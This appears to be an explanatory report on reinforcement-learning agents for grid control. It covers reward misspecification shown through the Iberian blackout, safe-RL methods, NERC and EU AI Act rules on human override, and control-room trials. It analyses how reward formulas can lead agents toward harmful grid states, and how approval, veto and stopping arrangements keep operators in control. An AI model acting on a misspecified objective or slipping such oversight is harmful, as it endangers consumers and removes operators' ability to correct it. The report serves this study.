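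Thirteen of the panel's 23 recommendations address root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel wants plants to respond to voltage directly, operators to automate the reactors, and Spain to apply the 420-kilovolt limit. It also recommends checking relay settings and having defence plans that can react to fast voltage changes. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

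### Higher reward, higher voltage

None of the causes in the panel's briefing involves a learning agent, so how an agent's reward would have changed that day is inferred here from the published formulas.

A transmission line both absorbs and supplies reactive power:

net absorption = X × current² − B × voltage²

X and B are fixed properties of the line. The first term shrinks quickly as the line's loading falls, while the second hardly changes. Suppose a line at a loading of 0.6 absorbs 100 MVAr and supplies the same amount. If lower exports halve its loading to 0.3, it absorbs only 25 MVAr, so it supplies a net 75 MVAr and pushes the voltage up. The table shows how this change affects four of the earlier training rewards, assuming every line behaves the same way.

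| Training reward | Loading 0.6 | Loading 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Line margin, per line | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Maximum loading | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| AlphaZero-style | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Constant survival | 1 | 1 |

Three of the rewards rise and the fourth stays the same, so the operators' measures against the oscillations would probably have counted as improvements under these formulas. An agent that acts only when a line is near its capacity would also have done nothing as the voltage rose.

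N-1 checks on line flows have the same gap. Albustami and Taha point out that standard contingency analysis examines flows and transmission voltages once the grid has settled. It doesn't cover the voltage that a plant's own relay measures, which may be on the other side of a transformer. Modern Power Systems reports that at Granada the first trip came from overvoltage protection on the 220-kilovolt side, while the 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts. A penalty for exceeding 420 kilovolts on the transmission side would have been zero when the transformer tripped.

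A constraint based on the official definition of a voltage violation would have recorded no overvoltage in Spain before the blackout. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the part of the final report that classifies the incident. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

### A collapse inside one time step

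The grid lost its last link 84 seconds after the first fast rise in voltage. An agent that observed the grid at 12:30 and again at 12:35 would have seen a working grid and then a blackout, with no chance to act in between.

Even a slow voltage collapse can happen between two of an agent's observations. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a collapse that begins with a disturbance at 10 seconds. A transformer gradually adjusts to restore the voltage on the consumers' side, which increases the demand for reactive power. A generator reaches its limit at about 90 seconds, and the voltage collapses at about 300 seconds. That is about 290 seconds after the disturbance, slightly less than one Grid2Op step.

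Shortening Grid2Op's time steps would not be enough to simulate fast events, because Grid2Op calculates a series of settled states. A simulator of fast events has to follow the generators, their controllers and the relays through time. A four-week episode has 8,064 steps of five minutes but would have about 24 million steps of a tenth of a second, so researchers train agents that handle fast events on episodes that last seconds.

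The step length also determines how far ahead a given discount factor makes an agent look. At five-minute steps, γ = 0.99 still gives substantial weight to rewards hours away. At steps of a tenth of a second, a reward one minute away keeps only 0.2% of its weight, so an agent trained with the same γ would have almost no incentive to prepare for events a minute ahead.

A slow agent could still have helped by preparing, for example by keeping more reactors in service or more reactive power in reserve before 12:32. To learn this, it would need either a reward for reserves or a simulator that computes the cascade between its decisions and ends the episode when the grid collapses. Once the first transformer had tripped, only fast equipment could help. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, which left the automatic controls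 of generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs (electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second).

Albustami and Taha propose a check that could run alongside an agent, although it involves no learning. For each possible event, such as a trip or a switching action, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the time the relay takes to operate, then looks for the cheapest fast action that keeps every voltage below its relay's setting. In tests on four benchmark grids and one with 2,000 buses, the method flagged every event that caused a second trip within that time. On the four benchmark grids, it also found actions that prevented the trips whenever it classified this as feasible. It needs relay settings and measurements that operators often lack, and it marks plants whose data are too poor for a conclusion. It leaves out thermal overloads,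 so it would have to run alongside a check on line loading.

### A reward for shedding load

Since at least 2019, researchers have trained agents to act within a fraction of a second, but mostly against low voltage. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens after a short circuit on a grid with many air conditioners. The air conditioners' motors stall and can hold the voltage down for several seconds after the fault clears. Relays normally respond by cutting off load at each substation separately, which can disconnect more consumers than necessary.

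The agent worked on a simulated grid of 39 buses, or connection points. Every 0.1 seconds it could cut off a fifth of the original load at any of three of them. Its reward at each step was:

r = 260 × (sum of voltage shortfalls) − 150 × (load shed) − 3 × (invalid action)

The shortfall at a bus is its voltage minus the required voltage, or zero if the voltage meets the requirement, so it is never positive. The required voltage rises after the fault clears, from 0.70 of nominal to 0.80 after 0.33 seconds, 0.90 after 0.5 seconds and 0.95 after 1.5 seconds. An action is invalid if it sheds load at a bus that has none left. If any bus is still below 0.95 of nominal after four seconds, the reward is −1,000 instead.

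Huang and colleagues estimated a rough range for the weights by simulating random actions, then trained agents with several combinations and kept the one that performed best. As in RL2Grid, the weights therefore don't come from an estimate of what an outage costs consumers.

### Shed now, or wait half a second?

Suppose that two seconds after the fault clears, the voltage at one bus is 0.85 per unit, 0.10 below the requirement, and the other buses meet the requirement. The penalty is 26 points per step. Shedding 40 MW, a fifth of the load at the largest site, adds a penalty of 60 points if one unit of load is 100 MW. The recovery times in this example are invented.

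| Outcome | Voltage penalty | Shedding penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shed 40 MW, voltage recovers in 0.2 seconds | −52 | −60 | −112 |
| Wait, voltage recovers in 0.4 seconds | −104 | 0 | −104 |
| Wait, voltage recovers in 1 second | −260 | 0 | −260 |
| Wait, voltage is still low after the four-second deadline | −520 | 0 | −1,520 after the first failed step |

Waiting is better only if the voltage would recover by itself within about 0.43 seconds. If recovery would take a full second, the agent cuts off 40 MW of consumers to avoid 0.8 seconds of low voltage. With a load weight of 600 instead of 150, the total penalty for shedding would be 292 points, and the agent would wait instead.

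Other design choices shift this balance without changing the weights. If the formula counts all eight voltages the agent observed and they sag together, the penalty is 208 points per step, and shedding is worthwhile even if it ends the sag only one step sooner. Halving the step length would double the voltage penalty per second but leave the penalty for shedding the same. A designer who adds a voltmeter or speeds up the controller would therefore make the agent more likely to disconnect people.

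The unit of load matters just as much, but the paper doesn't give it for this test. The 100 MW in the example comes from the paper's other test system. Huang and colleagues attribute a 277-point gap between two controllers mainly to 41 MW of extra shedding, but at 100 MW per unit that shedding would deduct only 61 points. If shedding explained the whole gap, the penalty for 40 MW would be about 272 points, and waiting a second would be the better choice.

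The formula also penalizes lost load only once, when the agent sheds it, so consumers who get their power back after ten minutes count the same as those who wait ten hours.

The reward does not penalize high voltage, so a bus at 1.15 earns the same as a bus at 1.00. The paper's general problem statement includes both upper and lower limits, but the reward keeps only the lower ones. This is sensible when stalled air conditioners are holding voltage down. But during the 16 seconds when Spain's voltage was above 1.1, the agent would have received a perfect score on the voltage part of this reward. Its only action, shedding load, would also have tended to raise the voltage further.

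### Did the emergency agent do better?

Huang and colleagues tested the agent on 960 scenarios. In the 462 that needed load shedding, it earned a higher reward than conventional relays 92% of the time. They also compared it with a controller that uses a model of the grid to calculate the best response. The agent did better 57% of the time when that model was accurate and 91% of the time when two of the model's parameters were off by 10%. The agent's computing time averaged 0.13 seconds, compared with almost 24 seconds for the other controller.

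The agent's speed and tolerance of modelling errors are real advantages. But it was judged by the same reward it was trained on, so the results don't show whether an operator would agree that it made the better choices. The evidence is stronger in one detailed scenario, where the agent shed 120 MW less at one bus than the relays did and voltages recovered faster. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also included a time-varying recovery standard in the reward and reported faster and more effective control than a conventional relay.

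Huang and colleagues trained a second agent to keep generators in step with each other by controlling a brake, a large resistor that absorbs surplus power after a fault. The reward penalised brake use and swings in generator speed, with a penalty of 1,000 for a loss of synchronism. On a four-generator system, the agent kept the grid stable in all 220 test scenarios, including some with faults longer than the grid could survive without the brake. The Iberian grid also lost synchronism late in its collapse, but this resulted from plants disconnecting, which a brake would not have prevented.

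### Barriers and stability guarantees

With a fixed penalty, the agent can still break a limit if it earns enough reward elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* and later work address this problem. One approach is to use a barrier function, which becomes more restrictive as the grid nears a limit. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) applies this approach to grid emergencies.

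In one common form, the designer defines a margin *h* that is positive when the grid is safe, and allows only actions that satisfy:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

For an upper voltage limit of 1.10, the margin *h* is 1.10 minus the voltage. At a voltage of 1.05 the margin is 0.05, and with α = 0.2 the next margin must be at least 0.04, so the voltage may rise to 1.06 at most. At 1.09 it may rise only to 1.092. The controller therefore has to slow the rise well before the voltage reaches the limit.

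This works only if some available action satisfies the condition. At 12:32:57 in Spain, a controller that could only request manual reactor switching would have had no such action. The limit also has to apply to the right voltage. A barrier at 1.10 per unit on the 400-kilovolt side would not have protected the Granada transformer, which tripped when that side was at 1.045 per unit.

Stability guarantees often use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that must shrink over time. For frequency, a simple choice is the squared deviation from 50 hertz. A controller that cuts the deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 hertz reduces this function from 0.04 to 0.01. If the designer can prove that the function always shrinks, the grid must settle. Real proofs also have to cover the generators' motion. They hold only for the modelled equipment and a certain range of conditions, and in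 Iberia the equipment changed every few seconds as plants disconnected.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers both families of methods and their applications, including robots, cars and power-system stability. Recent grid work includes *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026). Microgrids are small local networks, so a guarantee for one doesn't necessarily hold for a continental grid.

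*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) trains a topology agent on a 118-bus grid and uses a language model to refine some of its actions during training. The monthly voltage violation ratio ranged from 0.015 to 0.043 without intervention, and the agent brought it below 0.005. That is a large improvement, but a short event may barely change a monthly ratio. If the ratio were a share of time, 0.005 would equal about 50 minutes of violations a week, and the 16 seconds in Spain would add less than 0.00003 to a week's ratio.

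*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on missing reward terms. It compares agents trained only to respect thermal limits with agents also trained to damp small oscillations. On 500 load patterns not seen in training, both kinds used redispatch to keep flows within limits. Only the agents with the damping objective learned to adjust generators' voltage settings, and they damped oscillations much better. For the thermal-only agents, damping depended mainly on chance variations in load, as it did under a business-as-usual policy.

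An agent that handles overloads well may learn nothing about stability unless its reward includes it. But adding one objective can create a need for another. In Iberia, measures that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage. A reward that included damping and line loading but not high voltage would have favoured those measures both for the damping and for the lower line loading.

### Which parts of a cascade have a reward

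| Part of the cascade | In the rewards discussed here | On the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| Line overload | Included in most competition rewards | Operators, then line protection |
| Oscillations | Included in the 2026 damping objective and the brake agent's reward | Generator controls and operators |
| Low voltage after a fault | Included in the 2019 load-shedding reward | Generator controls and load-shedding relays |
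| High voltage | Absent from the competition and load-shedding rewards | Reactors and plants' voltage controls |
| Plants tripping on overvoltage | No separate term | Relays at each plant |
| Loss of synchronism | Included in the brake agent's reward | Protection that separates the grids |
| Load shedding | Priced by amount in 2019, ends the episode in Grid2Op | Automatic schemes, or operators as a last resort |
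| Restoration | Absent, because the episode has ended | Operators, over many hours |

Each reward covers only part of the cascade, and the agents were trained with different simulators, time steps and actions, so adding the formulas together would not produce an agent that could handle the whole sequence. The most important gap in Iberia was the link between high voltage and plants disconnecting, which depends on relays that neither the agent nor the operator controls.

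Adding a voltage term to the reward would not be enough to close the gap. Some Spanish plants tripped at lower voltages than the rules required them to withstand. A simulator that assumed those plants followed the rules would have kept them connected, and an agent trained in it would have learned that those voltages were safe.

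## Who must be able to overrule an automated controller

North American regulators require qualified people to be in charge of the grid, and an independent review of certain automatic schemes before they go into service. They don't require a person to approve every automatic action, because many of the events that relays and generator controls handle are over before a person could decide what to do. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require that people can understand, disregard and stop some AI systems.

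These rules all concern human override, which is a person's authority and practical means to reject, stop or reverse an automated action. A regulator can grant the authority, but whether the person has enough time to use it depends on the grid.

### The people in charge in North America

NERC's operations standard requires every transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting directly or by issuing Operating Instructions. Power stations and distribution companies must obey them unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* gives reliability coordinators the same duty to act across their wider areas.

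NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If an agent sent a redispatch order straight to a power station, the owner could reasonably ask whether it had the same duty to obey as it would if a human operator had issued the order.

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires certified operators in the real-time positions that control the grid. Transmission operators' areas of competency include emergencies, protection and voltage. Uncertified personnel can do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. The standard doesn't mention software, but an agent can't hold a certificate, so the natural reading is that the certified operator answers for what the agent does. That could be uncomfortable for the operator, since the organisers of the 2020 competition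 thought some of the winning agent's switching sequences were too complex for people to work out.

Both duties are binding in the United States. Once FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it on its own. Dates differ in Canada, where Alberta's version of the certification rule, AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, takes effect in July 2029 at the earliest.

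NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory, so an operator could depart from it without breaching a standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, takes a cautious line, describing machine learning as decision support that gives staff insights and recommendations. This describes a useful role for these tools but doesn't legally limit what they may do.

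NERC can also issue alerts, which fall between advice and a standard. In May 2026 it published a guideline on very large electricity consumers, which Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026) describes as voluntary. But it also issued its highest level of alert about computing loads. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), this alert sets out seven actions that grid companies must implement, with responses due by 3 August 2026. NERC could in principle issue a similar alert about learning controllers.

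### Automatic schemes that already act alone

The closest precedent for an autonomous agent is a remedial action scheme. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) gives the official definition as a scheme that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically corrects them, for example by tripping generators, cutting off load or reconfiguring the grid.

Suppose a 300 MW power station feeds a city through two lines rated at 200 MW each (the figures are invented, but NERC gives a similar example). If one line trips, the scheme protects the other by immediately cutting the station's output to 200 MW. Without the scheme or another remedy that is quick enough, the operator would have to hold the station at 200 MW all the time, which would cost more.

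NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, the standard that FERC approved in that order, requires a scheme's owner to give the reliability coordinator a description of the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes and the studies behind it. The coordinator normally has four months to review this, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems before the scheme goes into service. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme.

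If one faulty component makes the scheme operate by mistake, the grid must stay stable, avoid cascading failure and remain within its equipment and voltage limits. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the planning rules require for that event. In the example, a false signal would remove 100 MW of generation while both lines were healthy, and the rest of the grid would have to make up for it. A broken communication link would leave 300 MW on a 200 MW line, so the scheme probably needs a second link.

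Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years, and owners test it at least every six. Each time a scheme operates, or fails to, the owner normally has 120 days to analyse whether the right conditions triggered it and whether it had any adverse effect. A deficiency leads to a corrective plan within six months.

Some of these requirements are looser for "limited impact" schemes, which can't contribute to a cascade or voltage collapse by operating wrongly or failing to operate. The reliability coordinator decides which schemes qualify. NERC accepted an existing category from western North America as a starting point. It covers schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation.

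### Could a learned policy pass the same review?

A learned policy produces an action for any state of the grid, including states nobody anticipated, so the conditions under which it acts are hard to call "predetermined". A designer could restrict the agent to acting only after the loss of a listed line and to choosing from a short list of actions. RL2Grid's agents, for instance, chose from 50 topology actions.

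With 50 actions, the test for operation by mistake looks feasible. Reviewers could simulate each action in each representative state, as if the agent had taken it for no reason. But a faulty agent might act again five minutes later, and again after that. A list of 50 actions allows 125,000 sequences of three, and a list of 70,000 allows about 340 trillion. Limiting the agent to one action until an operator re-enables it would keep the test manageable.

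An agent could also pass the test for failure to operate if it had a backup. Duplicating the agent would protect against a broken computer but not against reward misspecification, since both copies would make the same mistake. This is the biggest gap in the precedent, because NERC's failure tests concern malfunctioning components, such as a relay or a communication link. A policy could switch off a useful line because its reward favoured low loading, even with every component working properly.

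A reviewer might still catch the problem, because NERC's checklist includes checking whether the scheme's actions meet their performance objectives for the intended events. But that depends on the studies the owner submits. If these use the simulator and loading measure that the agent trained on, they could easily fail to reveal the problem too.

The owner also needs a new review for any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors. NERC says that lowering the flow at which a scheme arms itself from 500 to 450 MW needs no review, but engineers can predict the effect of that change. Retraining would almost certainly count as a change of logic, because new neural network weights can change the response in any state. An agent that kept learning in service couldn't comply with the review requirement at all.

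Analyzing each operation afterward would also become impractical. The standard suits schemes that act rarely, but an agent that acts every five minutes could operate 288 times a day.

The most plausible candidate is a policy that stays fixed after training, controls a small area and acts only after listed faults. It might even qualify as limited impact, since one of NERC's examples is a local scheme that cuts load or generation to relieve an overloaded line. Such a policy would have a much smaller job than the competition agents, which ran a whole grid.

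### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The Act as adopted defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to the preamble, this category covers systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as a system for monitoring water pressure.

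An agent that clears overloads by itself seems to fit, although one could argue that a grid that came to depend on it would need it to function. A program that forecasts wind output for traders probably doesn't fit. An assistant that recommends switching actions is harder to classify. Its bad recommendations do no damage unless an operator follows them, but its purpose is still to protect the grid. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. It also directs the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk, which operators will need for borderline cases like this one.

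Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

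The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The first requirement could be the most demanding for a grid agent. In the earlier example of a one-step check, the agent proposed switching off one of three lines to a city, and the simulation showed an acceptable loading of 0.95. An operator who sees only that number has the legal power to reject the action but no obvious reason to, because the danger appears only in an N-1 calculation. If the operator's screen leaves out the same information as the agent's reward, the operator will tend to miss the same errors.

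None of these obligations applies yet. National Law Review (2026) reports that the EU postponed the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement was made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI embedded in products under certain EU product-safety laws. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. As adopted, the Act covers most such systems only if their design changes significantly after the application date, so in Europe too, a lot may depend on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

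### How long a person has

Utilities could give an agent one of four levels of authority. It could advise only, act once somebody approves, act unless somebody vetoes the action in time, or act by itself within fixed limits.

To compare them, suppose an operator takes one minute to notice an alarm, then either six minutes to work out a remedy with the agent's advice and order it, or two minutes to review one specific proposal. These times are invented, and real ones will vary a lot.

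The overload in the table is on a line that can carry the extra current for 20 minutes, and the remedy is a redispatch that takes ten minutes. The slow voltage collapse is the simulated one described earlier. The alarm sounds when a generator reaches its limit, about 210 seconds before the end, and the remedy takes ten seconds. The last column uses the 84 seconds between the first fast voltage rise in Spain and the loss of the final link to France, generously assuming that the alarm sounds at the start and that a ten-second remedy exists.

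| Arrangement | Overload | Slow voltage collapse | Overvoltage in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Time to decide; remedy complete at 17 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Approval before action | Time to review; complete at 13 minutes | Time to review; complete 20 seconds before collapse | Too late |
| Three-minute veto window | Time to review; complete at 13 minutes | Time to review; complete 20 seconds before collapse | Too late |
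| 30-second veto window | Review ends after the action starts; complete at 10.5 minutes | No time to review; complete at 40 seconds | No time to review; complete at 40 seconds |
| Autonomous within limits | Review ends after the action starts; complete at 10 minutes | No time to review; complete at 10 seconds | No time to review; complete at 10 seconds |

In the slow overload, the operator has time to intervene under every arrangement in the table. Even if the agent acts immediately, less than a third of the redispatch has taken place when the operator finishes reviewing it three minutes later, so the operator can cancel the rest. A topology action leaves no time for this because it takes effect as soon as the switch moves.

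A veto window long enough for a proper review is no faster than approval. If nobody answers, however, the agent does nothing under the approval rule but goes ahead under the veto rule. Going ahead is probably better for a well-tested remedy to a real overload. But if the agent's reward may be misspecified, going ahead means that actions go unreviewed when operators are busiest. Reviews also take time. If the agent makes a proposal every five minutes and each takes two minutes to review, the operator spends 24 minutes of every hour on reviews.

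Requiring approval barely works in the slow voltage collapse, with a margin of only 20 seconds. By then the remedy may also have to be larger, for example cutting off more consumers than would have been enough at the start. In the overvoltage case, a 30-second veto window would let the agent finish 17 seconds before the first transformer tripped, but the operator would still be reading when the window closed, so the veto would only delay the agent's action.

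The same problem arises on the demand side. According to ReliabilityFirst's account of the alert on computing loads, NERC has seen large consumers cut their demand and significant oscillations develop within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response.

For fast events, people therefore have to use their authority beforehand. They can decide when to arm the controller, how much load it may disconnect and which equipment it may operate. In Spain, operators had no time to approve anything at 12:33, but they could have armed an automatic reactor scheme that morning if they had had one. NERC already requires transmission operators to monitor the status of remedial action schemes, and they would need to monitor an armed agent in the same way.

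### Stopping the agent does not restore the grid

A grid keeps running after its agent stops, with whatever flows and faults it had a moment earlier. Halting the agent "in a safe state" therefore requires much more than a stop button, which is usually enough for a factory robot.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. In the two-step manoeuvre described earlier, the first switch briefly overloads a line and the second relieves it. An operator who stops the agent between the two leaves the line overloaded, so the fallback must be able to finish the sequence or undo it.

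Undoing a long sequence of a controller's actions takes time. Under Grid2Op's default limit of one substation per five-minute step, reversing 20 substation changes takes 100 minutes, and some of the layouts along the way may be insecure. Operators also can't quickly bring back a power station that needs 40 minutes to start.

A sensible approach is to treat the loss of the agent as one more contingency on the operator's list. The grid passes if:

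time until a limit is broken > time for a person to take over + time for the remedy to work

In the overload example, an operator might need eight minutes to take over without advice and another ten to redispatch. The total of 18 minutes is within the 20 that the line can withstand. If the line could carry the overload for only 15 minutes, the test would fail, and the agent should not have been allowed to bring the grid into that state. The test closely follows NERC's rule that the failure of a single component in a remedial action scheme must not leave the grid performing below the standard.

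No handover is quick enough to stop a voltage collapse, so the fallback must be automatic too, and it should be independent of the agent. If the agent fails because its measurements have frozen, a backup that uses the same measurements will also fail, and the operator's screens may too. NERC requires control centres to have redundant equipment for exchanging data and to test it at least every 90 days. If a test fails, the operator must start restoring the backup within two hours. Utilities could rehearse the loss of an agent in a simulator just as often, to measure how long staff need to take over.

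Staff will probably need less time to take over a grid if they recognise its layout. This is a reason to include a penalty for unfamiliar layouts in the agent's reward. Most competition teams left this penalty out, which made sense because nobody had to take over from their agents.

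## Trials of AI agents and assistants in control rooms

As of December 2026, no transmission operator is documented to have let a learned policy switch equipment without a person's approval. One AI assistant is in use in a European control room, but it doesn't learn by reinforcement. The learning agents closest to controlling real equipment are in China, and nearly all public information about them comes from their developers or the state news agency.

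| System | Where it has run | Reinforcement learning? | Advises or acts | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Control room of TenneT, a Dutch and German grid operator | No | Advises | TenneT staff and university researchers |
| Jiangsu voltage agent | A provincial control centre in China | Yes | Chooses voltage settings, but it is unclear whether power stations applied them | Its developers |
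| East China voltage and line-flow agents | An unnamed provincial control centre | Yes | Unclear | Their developers |
| Xinchang dispatch agent | A county distribution grid in Zhejiang, China | Yes | Acts, but it is unclear whether a person approves | Xinhua, the state news agency |
| AINETUS | Simulator, with a software test planned at RTE | Partly | Advises | Its developers |
| enliteAI's assistant | Simulator | Yes | Advises | Its developers |

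*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

### The assistant in use at TenneT

TenneT tried reinforcement learning before it chose another method. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, simulated part of the 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands, where new solar parks were likely to overload lines. The agent could rearrange seven substations. Changing one substation gives about 200 possible layouts, and changing three gives about 600,000. A program that picked the best single change at each step left some overloads, while a simple learning agent removed all of them by changing two or three substations.

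GridOptions, the tool that TenneT later put in its control room, searches for ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours. It uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for many good plans that differ from one another. Operators see evidence for and against each plan, then decide and carry out the actions themselves. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, argue that this reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust, compared with a single recommendation that operators can only accept or reject. Because operators choose among several plans, nobody has to fix the weight of each objective in advance, but operators still can't weigh an objective that the tool doesn't calculate.

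All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in the evaluation. On scales of 0 to 100, they averaged 90 for completing tasks with the tool and 69 for trust in AI. Three of them also rated its usability at 92 and the workload at 0. The researchers had picked two of those three for doing especially well on the tasks.

The task score measured whether operators could work through 11 steps in the interface, so it doesn't show whether they chose better plans than they would have without the tool. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. Poor advice is the most important case to test for reward misspecification. Researchers could mix in some plans that have low line loadings but fail an N-1 check, then count how many the operators reject.

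### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

The evaluation received European Union funding through AI4REALNET, a €4 million research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, coordinates the project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report, sets out three levels of control:

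- full human control, with AI as an adviser;
- co-learning, in which people and AI learn from each other;
- full AI control, under human supervision.

GridOptions is at the level of full human control, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes.

The project's grid software, AINETUS, is now open source. The project's partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, three research institutes, two universities and enliteAI, the Austrian company that won the 2022 competition. Bessa's *AINETUS* lists several reinforcement learning agents, a fast power-flow solver and functions that predict when an agent will fail. The operator interface shows a live view of the grid, a timeline of events, risk notifications and suggestions that the operator can adopt.

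Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes two electricity use cases. In one, the assistant uses control-room data to find and relieve overloads. In the other, it moves from the simulator to real operation, where it has to alert the operator if the data are too limited for it to work alone. Such an alert could catch many errors caused by bad measurements, but it would not catch a misspecified reward, because an agent with perfect data can still recommend an insecure layout.

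AI4REALNET's progress report to September 2025 lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but it contains no measurements from operators. Bessa planned to combine the AINETUS components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, which would test the software but not on the French grid. The small GridOptions study is therefore still the project's best evidence on workload and trust, and it doesn't cover decision quality.

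A separate German system goes further towards N-1 security by including an N-1 assessment in its agents' training. Jendrian (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, announced a demonstration of these agents, which rearrange the grid after a failure. They can choose only valid switching actions in a detailed model of each substation, which addresses one of the gaps that RL2Grid's developers identified. The agents run on a test network, so this is still a simulation.

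### Grid Mind and the Jiangsu pilot

State Grid, which runs most of China's grid, had more ambitious plans. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), from its research laboratory in California, presented a voltage-control agent that would at first assist operators and later become the core of a "power system operation ROBOT". In this design, a supervisor verifies each suggested action before it takes effect. The laboratory's team, Geirina, won RTE's 2019 competition.

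In November 2019, the laboratory installed a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype without using the name Grid Mind. Every five minutes, the agent received the state of the grid around Zhangjiagang, a city with 45 substations, and chose voltage settings for 12 generators. It had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times nominal and lines within their ratings, while cutting energy losses by at least 0.5%.

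The published reward has four cases:

- If any limit is broken: −(overload ÷ 10) − (voltage violation ÷ 100)
- If all limits hold and losses fall: 50 − 1,000 × change in losses
- If all limits hold and losses rise by 2% or more: −100
- Otherwise: −1 − 50 × change in losses

The voltage violation is the sum of (V − Vmax) × (V − Vmin) over all buses outside their limits. Unlike the competition rewards, this reward penalises high voltage, but the penalty is tiny. The table treats voltages as fractions of nominal voltage and changes in losses as fractions of the original losses.

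| Result of an action | Reward |
|---|---|
| All limits hold, losses fall by 3.6% | 86 |
| All limits hold, losses rise by 1% | −1.5 |
| All limits hold, losses rise by 2% | −100 |
| One bus stays at 1.08, above the limit of 1.07 | −0.00001 |

As printed, the formula rewards the agent more for leaving the voltage too high than for correcting it when the correction slightly increases losses. With voltages in kilovolts on a 220-kilovolt grid, the penalty for the violation would be about 0.5, which is still smaller than 1.5. The agent has a strong incentive to correct the voltage only if it can also reduce losses.

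The agent could usually correct voltage violations and reduce losses together. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. Of the 1,019 with voltage violations, the agent fully corrected 1,014 and improved the other five. Losses fell by 3.6% on average. These results suggest either that the reward worked well enough in ordinary conditions or that the software used a different formula from the published one.

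The agent may have reduced losses by leaving less margin below the upper voltage limit. Carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so raising every voltage by 2% cuts losses by roughly 4%. An agent that learned this reward would tend to run voltages close to the limit of 1.07, because the reward gives no credit for staying further below it. Diao and colleagues don't report how close the voltages came, which an operator would want to know after the Iberian blackout.

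It is also unclear how much authority the agent had. Diao and colleagues write that it adjusted the generators' settings every five minutes, but their conclusion describes the evidence as "numerical simulations". They also mention a separate pilot, then underway, in which an agent's commands would directly switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. The published savings therefore seem to be calculations of what the settings would have done. No published results from the direct-control pilot have been found, so State Grid may have gone further than the public documents show.

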